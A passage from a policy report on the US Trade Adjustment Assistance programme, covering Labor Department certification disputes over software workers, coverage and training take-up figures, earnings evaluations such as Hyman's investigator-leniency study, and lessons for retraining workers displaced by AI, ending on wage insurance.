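The workers then sued, with lawyers who took the case for free. The Department asked for a voluntary remand and this time warned BMC that whoever signed the answers would be responsible for their accuracy. BMC's legal department took over the reply. The Department found that the Houston site copied software in bulk onto CDs and tapes and sold it in packages, and that BMC's imports of such software had risen while production in Houston had dropped. It certified the workers in December 2004, more than 16 months after they had lost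 their jobs. By then one of the four, still without full-time work a year after the layoff, had cashed in a retirement account.

Much of this information was already public. BMC's annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission described the work in Houston as manufacturing and said the company sold some of its software shrink-wrapped.

### Computer Sciences and the meaning of "article"

The CDs mattered because the Department read the law as treating software writing as a service, and TAA then covered only workers who made articles and some who supported that production. The Department counted a program as an article only if the firm copied it onto a physical object, such as a disk, and sold it widely. It reasoned that the tariff schedule, the official list of goods that can be subject to import duty, did not include code sent electronically, and that customs officers did not inspect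 it. This made some sense for a programme that began with tariffs, but it meant that two programmers doing the same work could get different decisions because one employer posted disks and the other used the internet. The Department also applied the rule outside the software industry, refusing a group of garment workers at Sun Apparel of Texas because they made their patterns on computers and sent them by email.

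Computer Sciences Corporation moved production of its Vantage-One insurance software from East Hartford, Connecticut, to India, according to Network Computing's *Feds Relent, Give Benefits To Programmers Who Lose Jobs To Offshoring*. Its former employees petitioned on 22 September 2003. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2006) gives the sequence of decisions that followed:

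| Date | Decision | The Department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Denied | The workers did not produce an article |
| February 2004 | Denied on reconsideration | They produced software, but the company had neither moved production abroad nor imported competing software |
| July 2004 | Denied after a voluntary remand | Storing and copying had stayed in the United States, and packing had not moved to India |
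| August 2005 | Denied after a court-ordered remand | The workers did not produce an article |
| March 2006 | Certified after another court-ordered remand | Software counts as an article however the firm delivers it |

Before the last of these decisions, Judge Nicholas Tsoucalas had called the physical-object rule "arbitrary and capricious". The Department conceded two months later, 30 months after the workers had filed.

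Other programmers waited even longer, more than three years in two cases before the U.S. Court of International Trade. The workers in *Former Employees of Electronic Data Systems Corp. v. Secretary of Labor* (2006) petitioned in December 2002, and those in *Former Employees of IBM Corp. v. United States Sec'y of Labor* (2006) petitioned in November and December 2002. The Department turned both groups down in early 2003 and did not certify them until the spring of 2006.

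Hardly any of this argument was about how much of the job loss was caused by trade, the question economists had expected to be difficult. In the Computer Sciences case, the two sides argued for two and a half years over whether what had moved to India counted as production of an article. A condition about the type of work can produce just as much litigation as a test of cause if the definition isn't updated as the work changes, even though it looks much easier to apply.

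### What the judge criticised and what the Department changed

Ridgway's criticism went well beyond software. Investigators believed employers' unsworn statements over documents workers had supplied, and they didn't check company websites or public filings. They also tended to stop investigating as soon as a group seemed to fail one condition. If the court then disagreed about that condition, the Department had to start again on the next one, so a case could go back and forth for years. The BMC workers' denial letter explained how to ask for reconsideration but did not mention that they could sue.

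Ridgway suggested remedies such as sending questions to a company's lawyers, requiring answers under oath and looking for independent evidence. A later rule addressed part of this complaint by requiring anyone who filled in a questionnaire to certify the answers.

The Department's clearest change was its 2006 policy on software, which it applied to several groups it had previously refused. One group, workers at Gale Group who converted periodicals into electronic form, had already gone to a higher court when the Department asked for the case to be returned, as Rader (2006) recorded in *Former Employees of Gale Group v. United States Secretary of Labor*. The Department had also relaxed its treatment of support staff in 2004. It had sometimes told people who provided services to a factory that the factory's own workers had to win certification first, but under the new approach it would check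 for itself whether trade had affected the factory. The 2009 law then covered service workers directly, which removed most of the reason to dispute what counted as an article for as long as that coverage lasted.

### Did quick decisions work well enough?

Most TAA cases were much shorter than these, partly because of the deadline, the group decisions and the loose causal standard. Few people challenged the decisions. Even in the BMC case, one certification covered everyone at the Houston site who lost a job between December 2002 and December 2006.

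This is a good defence of the procedure's speed, but much weaker evidence that the decisions were right. The Department easily met its deadline in the BMC case because it asked so few questions. GAO's *Proposed Re-employment Assistance Program* questioned the government's 1993 proposal for a 30-day limit on certifying workers hurt by NAFTA. Money was also a constraint. A government lawyer quoted by Ridgway pointed out that Congress had provided only a finite amount for investigations.

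Deciding for a whole group also means that each mistake affects more workers. In an earlier round of layoffs, in spring 2003, BMC had cut 104 jobs in Houston. The Department denied those workers' petition that autumn, also on the ground that BMC did not produce an article, and nobody appealed. The workers became eligible more than a year later, only because four colleagues laid off in the next round had gone to court.

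## How many displaced workers did the programme reach?

In the mid-2000s the Department of Labor certified roughly 130,000 workers a year for TAA. About half as many began drawing TRA, the programme's weekly income support, and about a third as many entered training. These figures exclude the probably many workers who lost jobs to trade but never belonged to a certified group.

### From petition to classroom, 2004 to 2006

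The table combines petition counts that GAO gave Congress in June 2007 with worker counts from the Congressional Research Service.

| Stage | Total, fiscal years 2004–2006 |
|---|---|
| Lost a job because of trade | Unknown |
| Petitions filed | 8,086 |
| Petitions investigated | 7,149 |
| Petitions certified | 4,685 |
| Workers those certifications covered | About 387,000 |
| Workers who knew they were covered | Unknown |
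| Workers who began drawing TRA | About 189,000 |
| Workers who entered training | About 127,000 |
| Workers who finished training | Unknown |

The rows cover somewhat different groups of workers. The 387,000 figure is the sum of estimates that companies made when the petitions were filed, often before they knew how many jobs they would cut. A certification also covered layoffs for two years, so somebody who started a course in 2006 may have belonged to a group certified in 2004. The percentages are therefore approximate, but about 49 percent of certified workers drew TRA and about 33 percent entered training. More workers drew TRA than entered training because those with a waiver could draw some TRA without training.

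The research firm Mathematica interviewed 2,226 participants for *Characteristics of Trainees and Training Programs* (2012). Most had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and 65 percent had pursued training. If a third of certified workers trained, and about two-thirds of participants did, then about half of certified workers must have participated in the programme. This rough estimate is fairly close to the TRA figure.

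The newer benefits reached few people. About 3,200 workers started on wage insurance in 2006, and about 6,900 received their first advance payment of the health insurance tax credit.

The table has no figure for workers who finished training, and the records of people leaving the programme were incomplete. Only half the states told GAO that their performance data included everyone who had left the programme, and nine states were still compiling the data by hand.

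### How many workers were never covered?

Equitable Growth compares the 130,000 workers a year with an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. This understates TAA's reach because it compares one year of certifications with several years of job losses. From 2003 to 2007 the Department certified about 732,000 workers, which is 37 percent of 2 million.

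Even that comparison is loose. Many of the 732,000 had lost their jobs to trade with countries other than China, so the share for China was lower than the comparison suggests. However, the 2 million is an estimate of how far employment fell short of what it would otherwise have been, so it includes some jobs that firms never created or never refilled, where nobody was laid off. An exact coverage rate isn't possible, but these numbers suggest the programme did not reach most of the people it was meant for.

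GAO came closer to a count of the missing workers in 2007, when Congress was considering whether to certify whole industries at once. GAO estimated how many more people would have been eligible in 2005 under various rules:

| Rule for certifying an industry | Eligible workers, 2005 |
|---|---|
| None (the actual system, layoff by layoff) | 118,000 |
| Three certified petitions within 180 days | 233,000 |
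| The same, and imports' market share up 10 percent in a year | 175,000 |
| The same, and imports' market share up 20 percent in a year | 144,000 |

So between 26,000 and 115,000 additional workers lost jobs that year in industries that trade was clearly harming. Some of them would have lost their jobs anyway, for instance because a clothing firm had moved its work to another state. GAO also extrapolated from 69 industries that it had not chosen at random. Even so, the top of the range suggests that the layoff-by-layoff system could have missed nearly as many people as it found.

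Other workers petitioned, but the law did not cover them. In fiscal year 2006 the Department denied 359 petitions because the workers did not make an article. About a third of those came from business services such as computer programming, and another third from airport services such as aircraft maintenance.

The Department certified the most workers during two crises, with about 685,000 in 1980, when the car industry was shedding jobs, and 287,061 in fiscal year 2010. The second peak came partly from a backlog, since petitions had more than doubled to 4,889 in 2009. Congress had also just opened the programme to service workers.

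### Disability and medical benefits did far more

People who lost work to imports, and their neighbours, could draw on other parts of the welfare system. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared US local labour markets that had specialised in goods China came to export, such as furniture and toys, with those that had not, between 1990 and 2007. Where exposure to Chinese imports grew by an extra $1,000 per worker over a decade, yearly government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per resident.

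TAA, which Congress had created to help workers hurt by trade, contributed 23 cents per person a year, about 0.4 percent of the extra money. Unemployment insurance added about $3.40, federal disability insurance $8.40 and medical benefits about $18, although the medical estimate was imprecise. In an area of 100,000 people, that would mean $840,000 more a year in disability payments and $23,000 more from TAA.

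These are payments to everyone in the area, so they don't show that particular workers went on disability insurance because TAA hadn't reached them. But they do suggest that the public cost of displacement was larger than TAA's small budget. Most of the cost was in other programmes, including disability insurance, which people seldom leave for a job.

### When nobody filed

Certification began with a petition, so a worker's chances depended on whether anyone nearby knew the programme existed. Equitable Growth describes unions as a major source of petitions and cites interview-based research finding that they also helped members claim the benefits. In a plant without a union, the petition had to come from the employer, a state official or (at that time) three of the workers.

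State agencies helped workers and employers prepare petitions and filed some themselves, but they first had to find out about the layoff. The WARN Act generally required notice only from employers with 100 or more workers, and GAO estimated in 2003 that employers gave notice in 36 percent of the mass layoffs and closures that seemed to require it. Officials had no routine way of hearing about smaller layoffs. The same gap would matter for workers displaced by AI if firms cut a few jobs at a time.

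The state depended on employers again after certification, because it needed their lists of names to write to the workers. Some firms could not or would not provide the lists promptly. Brookings' *Displaced workers need more than what economists are suggesting* adds that the letters were often written in technical language. Its author, who had done research in job centres around the country, calls the whole process "cumbersome and fraught with bottlenecks".

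The programme reached few workers at suppliers. Their petitions made up 7 percent of those certified from 2004 to 2006, and covered about 8,800 people in 2006. Petitions from firms that did finishing work were rarer still, at about 13 in three years. GAO notes that these firms qualified only if the trade involved Canada or Mexico, a limit that did not apply to suppliers.

Temporary staff often failed to qualify for TRA because it required 26 weeks of employment. Someone who had worked on a production line for five months got no allowance, even if imports had clearly caused the line to close.

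The programme could cover some of the workers laid off from a plant and not others. When Toro, which makes lawnmowers, closed an engine factory in Oxford, Mississippi, more than 100 people lost their jobs, but the Department found that trade had caused only 40 of the layoffs and certified only those workers. About 18 percent of the 40, or seven people, entered training, compared with 6 percent of their uncertified colleagues. Certification seems to have made a difference there, though the numbers are small.

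### Why certified workers stayed away

The Toro closure was one of five that GAO studied in 2005. The others were at a General Mills bakery-goods plant near St. Louis, a Lear car-carpet plant in rural Pennsylvania, a Weyerhaeuser paper mill in Washington state and a Sanmina-SCI circuit-board plant near Boston. GAO surveyed the workers by telephone, including those who had received no help. About 1,500 people had lost their jobs at the five sites.

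Most of the workers knew that some help existed. At every site, more than 70 percent attended a meeting about the services available, and between 72 and 100 percent visited a job centre. Attendance at the meetings was highest at Toro and Sanmina-SCI, which held them during paid working hours. These were all large closures, though, which officials would have noticed much more easily than the loss of a dozen jobs.

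The Department certified the General Mills workers several months after the layoffs began, and Missouri officials then had trouble finding people who had already left. The delay hurt the General Mills workers, who were significantly less likely to visit a job centre than workers at the other sites.

Workers knew much less about particular benefits. At four of the five sites, fewer than half of the people who had visited a job centre knew about the health insurance credit. At two sites, fewer than half of the older visitors knew about wage insurance. Some who did know about the health credit could not afford to use it. A family plan in Mississippi cost about $1,000 a month, of which the credit covered 65 percent at the time. The remaining $350 was equal to 41 percent of the state's maximum unemployment benefit.

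Far fewer people went into training, from 9 percent at Weyerhaeuser to 39 percent at Sanmina-SCI. Several things kept the numbers down.

Workers who trained gave up wages, because training had to be full-time. TRA paid no more than unemployment insurance, which in Mississippi was at most about $840 a month. The Toro workers who did not train had earned an average of $15.21 an hour, and those who found new jobs made about 81 percent of their old pay, or $12.32 an hour. That comes to about $1,970 for four 40-hour weeks. A worker who could get one of those jobs would therefore give up at least $1,100 a month before tax by training instead, or more than $13,000 over a year-long course. Somebody with a mortgage might reasonably refuse, even if the course was free and likely to pay off later.

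To qualify for TRA, workers had to enrol in training within 16 weeks of the layoff or 8 weeks of the certification, whichever came later. Someone laid off on 1 March had until 21 June if the Department certified their group in March, but until 27 July if it certified the group on 1 June. Officials told GAO that workers often could not tell which deadline applied to them. Nearly three-quarters of the states said enrolling people in time was a challenge, particularly after a large layoff. About the same proportion had said earlier that workers at least occasionally missed the deadline and lost their extended income support. GAO had asked the Department to track how often this happened, but the Department had not started by April 2007. Congress later extended the deadline to 26 weeks.

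Some workers could not find a suitable course. Lewistown, where the Lear plant closed, had no community college, and one worker would have had to commute about 50 miles each way for the course he wanted. Many colleges started their programmes only once or a few times a year, so workers used up weeks of income support while they waited, or settled for a shorter one. Others lacked the reading or maths skills to get in. At Sanmina-SCI, half the trainees needed remedial classes, such as English or preparation for a high-school equivalency certificate.

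**Workers got too little advice.** The law did not let states spend TAA training money on case managers, who could have helped workers choose a course and enrol before the deadline. Massachusetts used other federal funds instead, including a $540,000 emergency grant that paid for one-to-one help for the Sanmina-SCI workers. That site had the highest training rate of the five. The extra advisers may have contributed, although the remedial classes there probably helped too.

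The training money states received often didn't match their needs. The Department guaranteed each state at least 85 percent of its previous year's initial allocation, however few layoffs it had. Thirteen states used less than 1 percent of their 2006 funds during that year, while nine used more than 95 percent. Between 2004 and 2006 the number of trade-affected workers fell by about 80 percent in Kansas and rose by 80 percent in Missouri, but the Department then cut both states' allocations by about 15 percent.

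### Bad design, or a sensible choice?

Some of the people who stayed away did not need the programme. Among workers who never went to a job centre, between 47 and 71 percent told GAO that they didn't need help finding a job. They seem to have been right, since half or more of those who found work did so within three months. At Lear, workers who stayed away replaced 94 percent of their old pay, compared with 74 percent for those who visited the centre but did not train. But they had also earned more to begin with, so they were probably easier to employ, and staying away may not have helped them.

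Retirement explains more of the low training rate. At Weyerhaeuser, 57 percent of the workers were 55 or older, and more than half of those retired. Only 5 percent of the older group entered training. A low training rate at a mill with so many older workers is only weak grounds for criticising the programme.

GAO had made a broader version of this argument in 2000, when it attributed low training rates partly to low unemployment. But the training rate fell when jobs became scarce, which suggests that low unemployment was not the main reason. From 2009 to 2011, the number of people entering training was 22 percent of the number certified, down from 33 percent in 2004 to 2006, even though Congress had more than doubled the annual funding for training and related services in 2009 and 2010.

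This test is hard to interpret because Congress extended unemployment insurance during the recession, so workers could draw an income for much longer without enrolling in anything. Only 14,711 people began drawing Trade Readjustment Allowances in 2010, compared with 81,000 in 2004. If the extension explains the drop, that suggests some people had been enrolling mainly to keep their income rather than because they valued the courses.

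Brookings blames the programme's design, arguing that most displaced workers wanted to get back into a good job quickly, while TAA mostly offered them college classes that many found intimidating or irrelevant. The eight-week deadline for deciding was also badly suited to the many workers who were still in shock. One man whose employer had moved production to Mexico sold everything he owned, including his classic cars, before he accepted that he would have to go back to school.

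I would not treat the two explanations as rivals, because a worker can make a sensible choice from a bad set of options.

The Lear worker who faced a 50-mile commute and the Toro worker who would have lost $1,100 a month both had good reasons to turn down benefits, but part-time courses or a larger allowance might have changed their answers. Workers who had never heard of wage insurance, or whose layoff nobody reported, made no choice. The Department's take-up figures do not distinguish any of these people from the man who found a better job in a fortnight. A future programme could do so fairly cheaply by asking a sample of eligible workers, as GAO did at the five plants, whether they had known about each benefit and why they had turned it down.

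## Did retraining raise workers' earnings?

Most studies of TAA found that participants earned no more than similar unemployed workers three or four years after losing their jobs. One study with a stronger method found a gain of about $50,000 over ten years. The results differ mainly because researchers used different comparison groups and followed workers for different lengths of time.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

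TAA participants would probably have earned less than other jobseekers even if the programme had never existed. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), a summary of research for the Department of Labor, reports that eligible workers tended to be older and less educated than other jobseekers. They had also lost relatively well-paid jobs they had held for a long time. Workers like that usually take a large pay cut, whatever help they get.

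The timing of the benefits makes the problem worse. Workers could draw TRA only after their unemployment insurance ran out, usually at 26 weeks, so those who found a job sooner never drew it. If imports put 100 people out of work and 50 of them find new jobs within six months, only the other 50 can draw TRA. Comparing those 50 with 100 people who lost their jobs in another town, half of whom also found work within six months, would make TAA look harmful even if it had no effect.

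Other differences can make training look better than it is. People who sign up for a fifteen-month course may be more determined than those who don't. Many also enrol when their earnings are unusually low and would have partly recovered anyway, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Researchers can match workers on age, education and past wages, but not easily on determination or on personal contacts who can help them find work.

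A lottery would solve this, because chance alone would decide who got help. D'Amico and Schochet could not run one because TAA was an entitlement, so they could not deny it to workers who qualified.

### Comparisons with other unemployed workers

Equitable Growth summarises the earlier research, nearly all of which was discouraging. In a survey published in 1981, Mathematica compared workers who had started receiving TAA in 1976 with people who received only unemployment insurance, and concluded that TAA had done little to reduce the workers' losses. Decker and Corson (1995) found that TAA was reaching the right people in the late 1980s but that training had not raised trainees' earnings substantially in the first three years. Leah Marcal later reanalysed the same data with more controls for the workers' situation before the layoff and found no gain in earnings either.

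Reynolds and Palatucci (2012) found no statistical evidence that TAA improved its recipients' chances of employment overall. But recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find a job than those who did not, and their loss of earnings was 8 to 10 percentage points smaller. Marcal had also found that trainees were more likely to be working than recipients whose training requirement had been waived. These comparisons are fairly weak evidence that the courses themselves helped, because some workers got waivers for poor health or approaching retirement, and few of them were expected to go back to work.

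The largest evaluation covered workers whose groups the Department certified between November 2005 and October 2006. The researchers used records from 25 states, which had almost 90 percent of the country's eligible workers. They matched each participant with unemployed people from similar areas who lost their jobs at about the same time and were similar in age, education, health, past earnings and many other characteristics. They then interviewed both groups twice by telephone and followed about two-thirds of them for at least four years.

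About 66 percent of TAA participants received some training, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group, and participants spent about eight times as many weeks in training. The evaluation therefore compared TAA with the ordinary help available to unemployed people, which included some training.

The researchers knew that their main comparison group might be too successful, since it included people who had found work before their unemployment insurance ran out. They therefore ran a second comparison, with only those who had used up their insurance. That probably flatters TAA, because the promise of TRA and a free course gave participants a reason to let their insurance run out. The true effect should lie somewhere between the two results. Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, turned both into dollars:

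| Result for TAA participants | Compared with all matched UI claimants | Compared with those who used up their UI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the fourth year | About $3,300 lower | About the same |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | About the same | About three more |
| Net benefit to each participant over four years | −$26,837 | −$9,565 |
| Net benefit to society per participant | −$53,802 | −$27,494 |
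| Extra yearly earnings needed from year five to retirement for participants to break even | $2,124 | $757 |

Critics of TAA often quote its net loss of $53,802. Participants bore about half of that loss, mostly in wages they did not earn, and taxpayers and everyone else bore the rest. The figure leaves out any value TAA had in making trade agreements easier to pass.

Outcomes also differed between people who trained and people who only drew income support. Dolfin and Schochet found that trainees lost more over the four years, as expected given how much of that time they spent in class, but were catching up by the end. In the final quarter, their employment rate was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of comparison workers who had used up their unemployment insurance, and about equal to that of all the matched claimants. People who took the income support without a TAA course were still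 behind. Younger participants had closed the gap by the middle of the third year, but older ones had not closed it by the end of the four years.

Of the people who had trained for an occupation and were employed in the fourth year, only 37 percent worked in that occupation. This suggests that many had trained for work they couldn't get or didn't want.

### Using lenient and strict investigators as a lottery

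The economist Benjamin Hyman got closer to a lottery by using the differences between lenient and strict investigators. If it was largely luck which investigator a group of workers got, then it was partly luck whether they got TAA. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used that luck as follows:

1. He matched petitions to Census Bureau earnings records from 1990 to 2011, which let him follow workers from job to job. His main sample had 177,000 people who had worked fairly steadily before losing their jobs.
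2. For each petition, he calculated what share of the investigator's *other* petitions had succeeded. Leaving out the petition itself meant that a strong case could not make its own investigator look lenient.
3. He compared workers from the same narrow industry. He also adjusted for how many cases each investigator had handled in that industry, because supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload but partly by experience.
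4. He measured how much an investigator's leniency mattered. When an investigator's approval rate was 10 percentage points higher, a worker's chance of certification rose by about 6 points.
5. He compared what the workers earned in later years and attributed the difference in earnings to the difference in certification.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 workers get strict investigators and 1,000 similar workers get lenient ones, whose approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. The lenient investigators certify about 120 more workers. If their group later earns an average of $1,230 more per worker each year, the group's total earnings are $1.23 million a year higher. Investigators could have affected earnings only through certification, so the whole gain must come from the 120 extra workers certified, which works out to $10,250 a year each.

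Hyman's actual estimate was almost the same, averaging $10,256 a year from the second to the tenth year after the decision. These workers had earned about $26,900 a year before the layoff. They gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without TAA. About two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more often and the rest from higher pay.

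An average gain of $10,256 a year would come to about $92,000 over nine years, well above the ten-year total of $50,000. Part of the reason is probably that the records stopped in 2011. People who lost their jobs late in the period appear only in the early years after training, when the gains were largest, and this raises the yearly average. The ten-year total is the more conservative estimate because Hyman counted the years missing from his data as zero.

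Certified workers tended to come from industries that were declining faster, so simply comparing them with denied workers is misleading. In the same records, that comparison shows certified workers earning $964 a year less. The choice of comparison group can therefore matter a lot, since the other estimate was a gain of $10,256.

### How far to trust the $50,000

Hyman checked whether cases were assigned to investigators almost at random. Workers' characteristics barely predicted whether they would get a lenient investigator, and the two groups of workers had earned the same amounts for ten years before the decision. This is good evidence that the comparison was fair.

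The estimate applies only to borderline cases, though, meaning workers whom one investigator would have approved for TAA and another would have turned down. If cheap imports have obviously ruined a clothing factory, nearly any investigator will certify its workers, so the estimate doesn't cover them. Hyman did not find a difference in the effect between industries that were more and less open to trade, but the workers whom trade hurt most may still have responded differently. He also notes that some borderline workers may have lost their jobs to a mixture of trade and automation, which would make his result more relevant to AI.

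His sample also covered only 24 states and the District of Columbia, and left out Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin. It consisted mainly of stand-alone factories, many of them rural, and he excluded anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a laid-off accountant or programmer would do.

Several things could still bias the estimate:

- **Moves to other states.** A worker who took a job outside the 24 states would appear to have no earnings. TAA made people more likely to move, so this would make the gain look too small. Hyman got similar results from a group of neighbouring West Coast states, where fewer moves would have taken workers out of the data.
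- **Extra layoffs.** An employer who knew that TAA would look after its staff might let more of them go, including some of the better ones. Hyman avoided this by counting only people who had lost their jobs before the decision.
- **Uneven leniency.** The method assumes that a lenient investigator is at least as likely as a strict one to approve every kind of case. An investigator who was generous to car workers and harsh to textile workers would break that rule.

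The size of the result is also a problem. Hyman could see who had been certified but not who had used the benefits, and only about half of certified workers did. If the other half gained nothing, the average participant must have gained about $100,000, more than a third of ten years' pay at the old wage. It is hard to believe that a course of little more than a year usually raised earnings that much. Borderline workers may have used the programme more than others did, or the estimate may be too high.

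The result also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of income support, since many certified workers took only the income support. Hyman infers, plausibly, that the training was responsible, partly because he found no sign that the extra income had made people put off looking for work.

Even on these figures, the programme was a better investment for workers than for the public. Hyman estimated the yearly return to society at 17 percent if collecting taxes did no damage to the economy, 9.1 percent if each dollar of tax did 25 cents of damage, and zero if it did 75 cents. The extra tax workers paid on their higher earnings did not cover what the government spent on them.

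### Why the studies disagree

The short follow-up explains some of the disagreement. In the 2012 evaluation, participants were $26,837 worse off than all matched claimants after four years. To make up that loss by the tenth year, they would have had to earn about $4,500 a year more than the comparison group for six years, ignoring interest. The average gain Hyman found was more than twice that, so both studies could in principle be describing the same programme at different times.

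But the two studies' results also differ for years that both covered. The workers in Hyman's study were earning more than their comparison group soon after they finished training, while participants in the 2012 evaluation earned, at best, as much as the comparison group in their fourth year.

The recession could explain part of this. About half of the trainees in the evaluation finished their courses after it had begun, whereas many of the comparison workers had gone back to work while jobs were still plentiful. But it can't be the only reason researchers found no gains, because Decker and Corson found a similar result for the late 1980s, long before that recession.

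Selection is probably the most important difference. The evaluators matched workers on many characteristics but still compared people who had chosen to use TAA with people who had never had the choice. D'Amico and Schochet acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in ways they could not observe. Hyman's method handles this problem much better, so his finding of a gain deserves more weight than the earlier findings of none. His dollar estimate is less reliable than the finding itself, because it is so large and comes from a particular set of workers.

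The earnings gains were nearly twice as large in counties with high unemployment. Workers certified there became about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Too few people used TAA's relocation allowance for it to explain this. Hyman suggests that training opened up jobs in places and industries where the workers would otherwise not have looked or not have qualified.

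### Why the gains faded

After ten years, workers who had received TAA were earning the same amount per year as those who had not, so their lead in total earnings stopped growing.

The gains faded only in states where training was shorter than average. Hyman concludes that short vocational courses taught skills that employers wanted at the time but later became obsolete. He found no sign that TAA had raised workers' formal education, which is known to have longer-lasting effects on pay.

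Other explanations are possible. The gap may have closed just because workers without TAA took longer to recover, even if nobody's skills became obsolete. States that paid for longer courses may also have had better colleges or stronger economies. D'Amico and Schochet found that the length of training made no apparent difference to the results, although their comparison could not establish cause either.

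Some of the jobs people trained for fit Hyman's explanation. Between 2001 and 2007 the most common choices included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, along with medical assistant and nursing aide. Many workers from the men's clothing industry retrained as sewing-machine operators, which kept them in an industry already losing jobs to imports.

### Training with employers

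TAA usually sent people to a classroom and left them to find a job afterwards. Sector-based programmes instead pick an industry that is short of workers and offers a career, teach the skills its firms need, and help trainees find jobs and deal with problems that might make them drop out. Equitable Growth cites a considerable body of research, including work by the economist Lawrence Katz, that finds large and lasting benefits from these programmes. They are usually shorter than a college course, but they are intensive and therefore fairly expensive. They also depend on a nearby industry that is hiring.

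Apprentices already have a job while they train, and apprenticeships had the best results of any kind of training in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). Jacobs and Canedy analysed about 23 million records from the main federal workforce programme, which serves workers displaced for any reason. They scored each person on whether their pay had risen and whether their new job involved less of the routine work that computers can more easily take over.

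Apprentices may have done well partly because employers choose whom to take on. A firm that picks the most promising applicants will have good results even if its training is ordinary. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprentices still had an advantage when matched with similar people, but they warn that matching can't capture everything an employer sees. Their scores also leave out people who were still unemployed afterwards, which makes the whole system look more successful than it was.

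Still, an apprenticeship avoids two of TAA's main weaknesses. Trainees earn a wage while they learn, so they give up less income, and they don't have to guess which occupation will be hiring in two years. Yet the government has made little use of this approach. Less than 1 percent of TAA participants from 2000 to 2016 trained on the job or as apprentices, and apprenticeships made up about 2 percent of training in the main workforce programme in 2023–24.

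### Can workers in AI-exposed jobs retrain?

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) have since studied retraining for people from AI-exposed occupations in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*. Using records from the same federal workforce programme for 2012 to 2023, they compared people in about 108,000 spells of training with similar people who received only help looking for a job. The most exposed workers included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The Harvard Gazette (2025) lists movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers among the least exposed.

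Workers from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or roughly 14 percent, if they had trained. Their gain was about 25 percent smaller than that of workers from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another job with high AI exposure gained about $1,040 per quarter, less on average than those who trained for work AI was less able to do.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only the first three quarters after training. Data from the same stage of TAA would not have shown that its gains would fade. The researchers also had usable job information for only about a fifth of the trainees, and their main results include only people who were working both before and after the training. Caseworkers helped decide who could train and may have favoured applicants who seemed likely to succeed.

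The gains were also larger in recent years. In a version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* that adds data for 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) report that the return for workers from highly exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the rise to people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to more courses in skills that complement AI.

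Jacobs and Canedy are much less optimistic that the system moves people into safer jobs. They found that 45 percent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. But only about 5 percent of the people in their data had any training, so these figures mostly describe people who got advice and job leads. Among those who trained, about three-quarters earned more afterwards, but only 39 percent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 percent to work with fewer routine manual tasks.

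The two research teams also measured different things. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver has moved away from the desk work that language models can do, but not necessarily from routine manual work. Heavy-truck driving was the most common occupation after training, at 16 percent of trainees, and nursing was also popular. Self-driving vehicles could eventually expose the truck drivers to another form of automation.

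### If AI also changes the new job

Training pays off only if the new skill stays valuable long enough. An average TAA course cost about $15,000, and the workers in Hyman's study gave up about $10,000 in earnings, so the total cost was roughly $25,000 without counting income support. Suppose the course leads to a job that pays $6,000 a year more than the worker could otherwise have earned. Recovering the cost would take just over four years. If AI takes over the work after three years, the gain is only $18,000, which is $7,000 less than the training cost.

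Long courses are riskier when jobs change quickly, because workers have to predict further ahead what employers will want. Shorter courses reduce that risk, but the gains from TAA faded in the states with shorter courses. One option is to teach general skills, such as maths and writing, that are useful in many jobs. Another is to pay for a short course only when an employer has a vacancy, and to let workers return for more training if the job disappears. TAA was not designed for repeated use, because each new claim required another trade-related layoff.

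The state of the job market may matter even more than the choice of course. The $3,000 gains came when employers were unusually short of workers and had reason to hire people with new, untested qualifications. If AI put many people out of work at once, trainees would be competing for fewer openings, and those who were hired might simply displace other applicants. However, an earlier review of more than 200 job programmes, which Hyman and colleagues cite, suggested that programmes work better in weak markets. Neither finding comes from a period when a new technology was reducing demand for workers in many occupations at once.

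Many workers in jobs exposed to AI may not need retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 occupations by how well their workers could cope with changing jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million were better able to cope than the typical American worker, while 3.3 million were poorly placed to change jobs. A programme with limited money for long courses would do well to start with that smaller group, although they would still need jobs to move into afterwards.

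## Did wage insurance work better than retraining?

Wage insurance probably worked better than retraining over the first four years. Workers who could choose wage insurance went back to work about three months sooner than similar workers who had only TAA's other benefits, and earned roughly $18,000 more. Nobody knows which works better over a longer period, because retraining takes years to raise earnings and the best study of wage insurance stops after four.

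### How TAA calculated the payment

From age 50, displaced workers who took a lower-paid job could get half of the difference:

yearly payment = ½ × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

Payments stopped after two years or $10,000, whichever came first, and a worker whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year got nothing.

Suppose a 55-year-old machinist who earned $50,000 takes a job at $38,000. Wage insurance pays half the $12,000 gap, which is $6,000 a year, or $500 a month. The payments would total $12,000 over two years, but they stop after 20 months, when they reach the $10,000 cap. The machinist's income is $44,000 in the first year, $42,000 in the second and $38,000 after that. Most people lost less than this. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that 85 percent of recipients never reached the cap, and that the average recipient got about $5,600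 in total.

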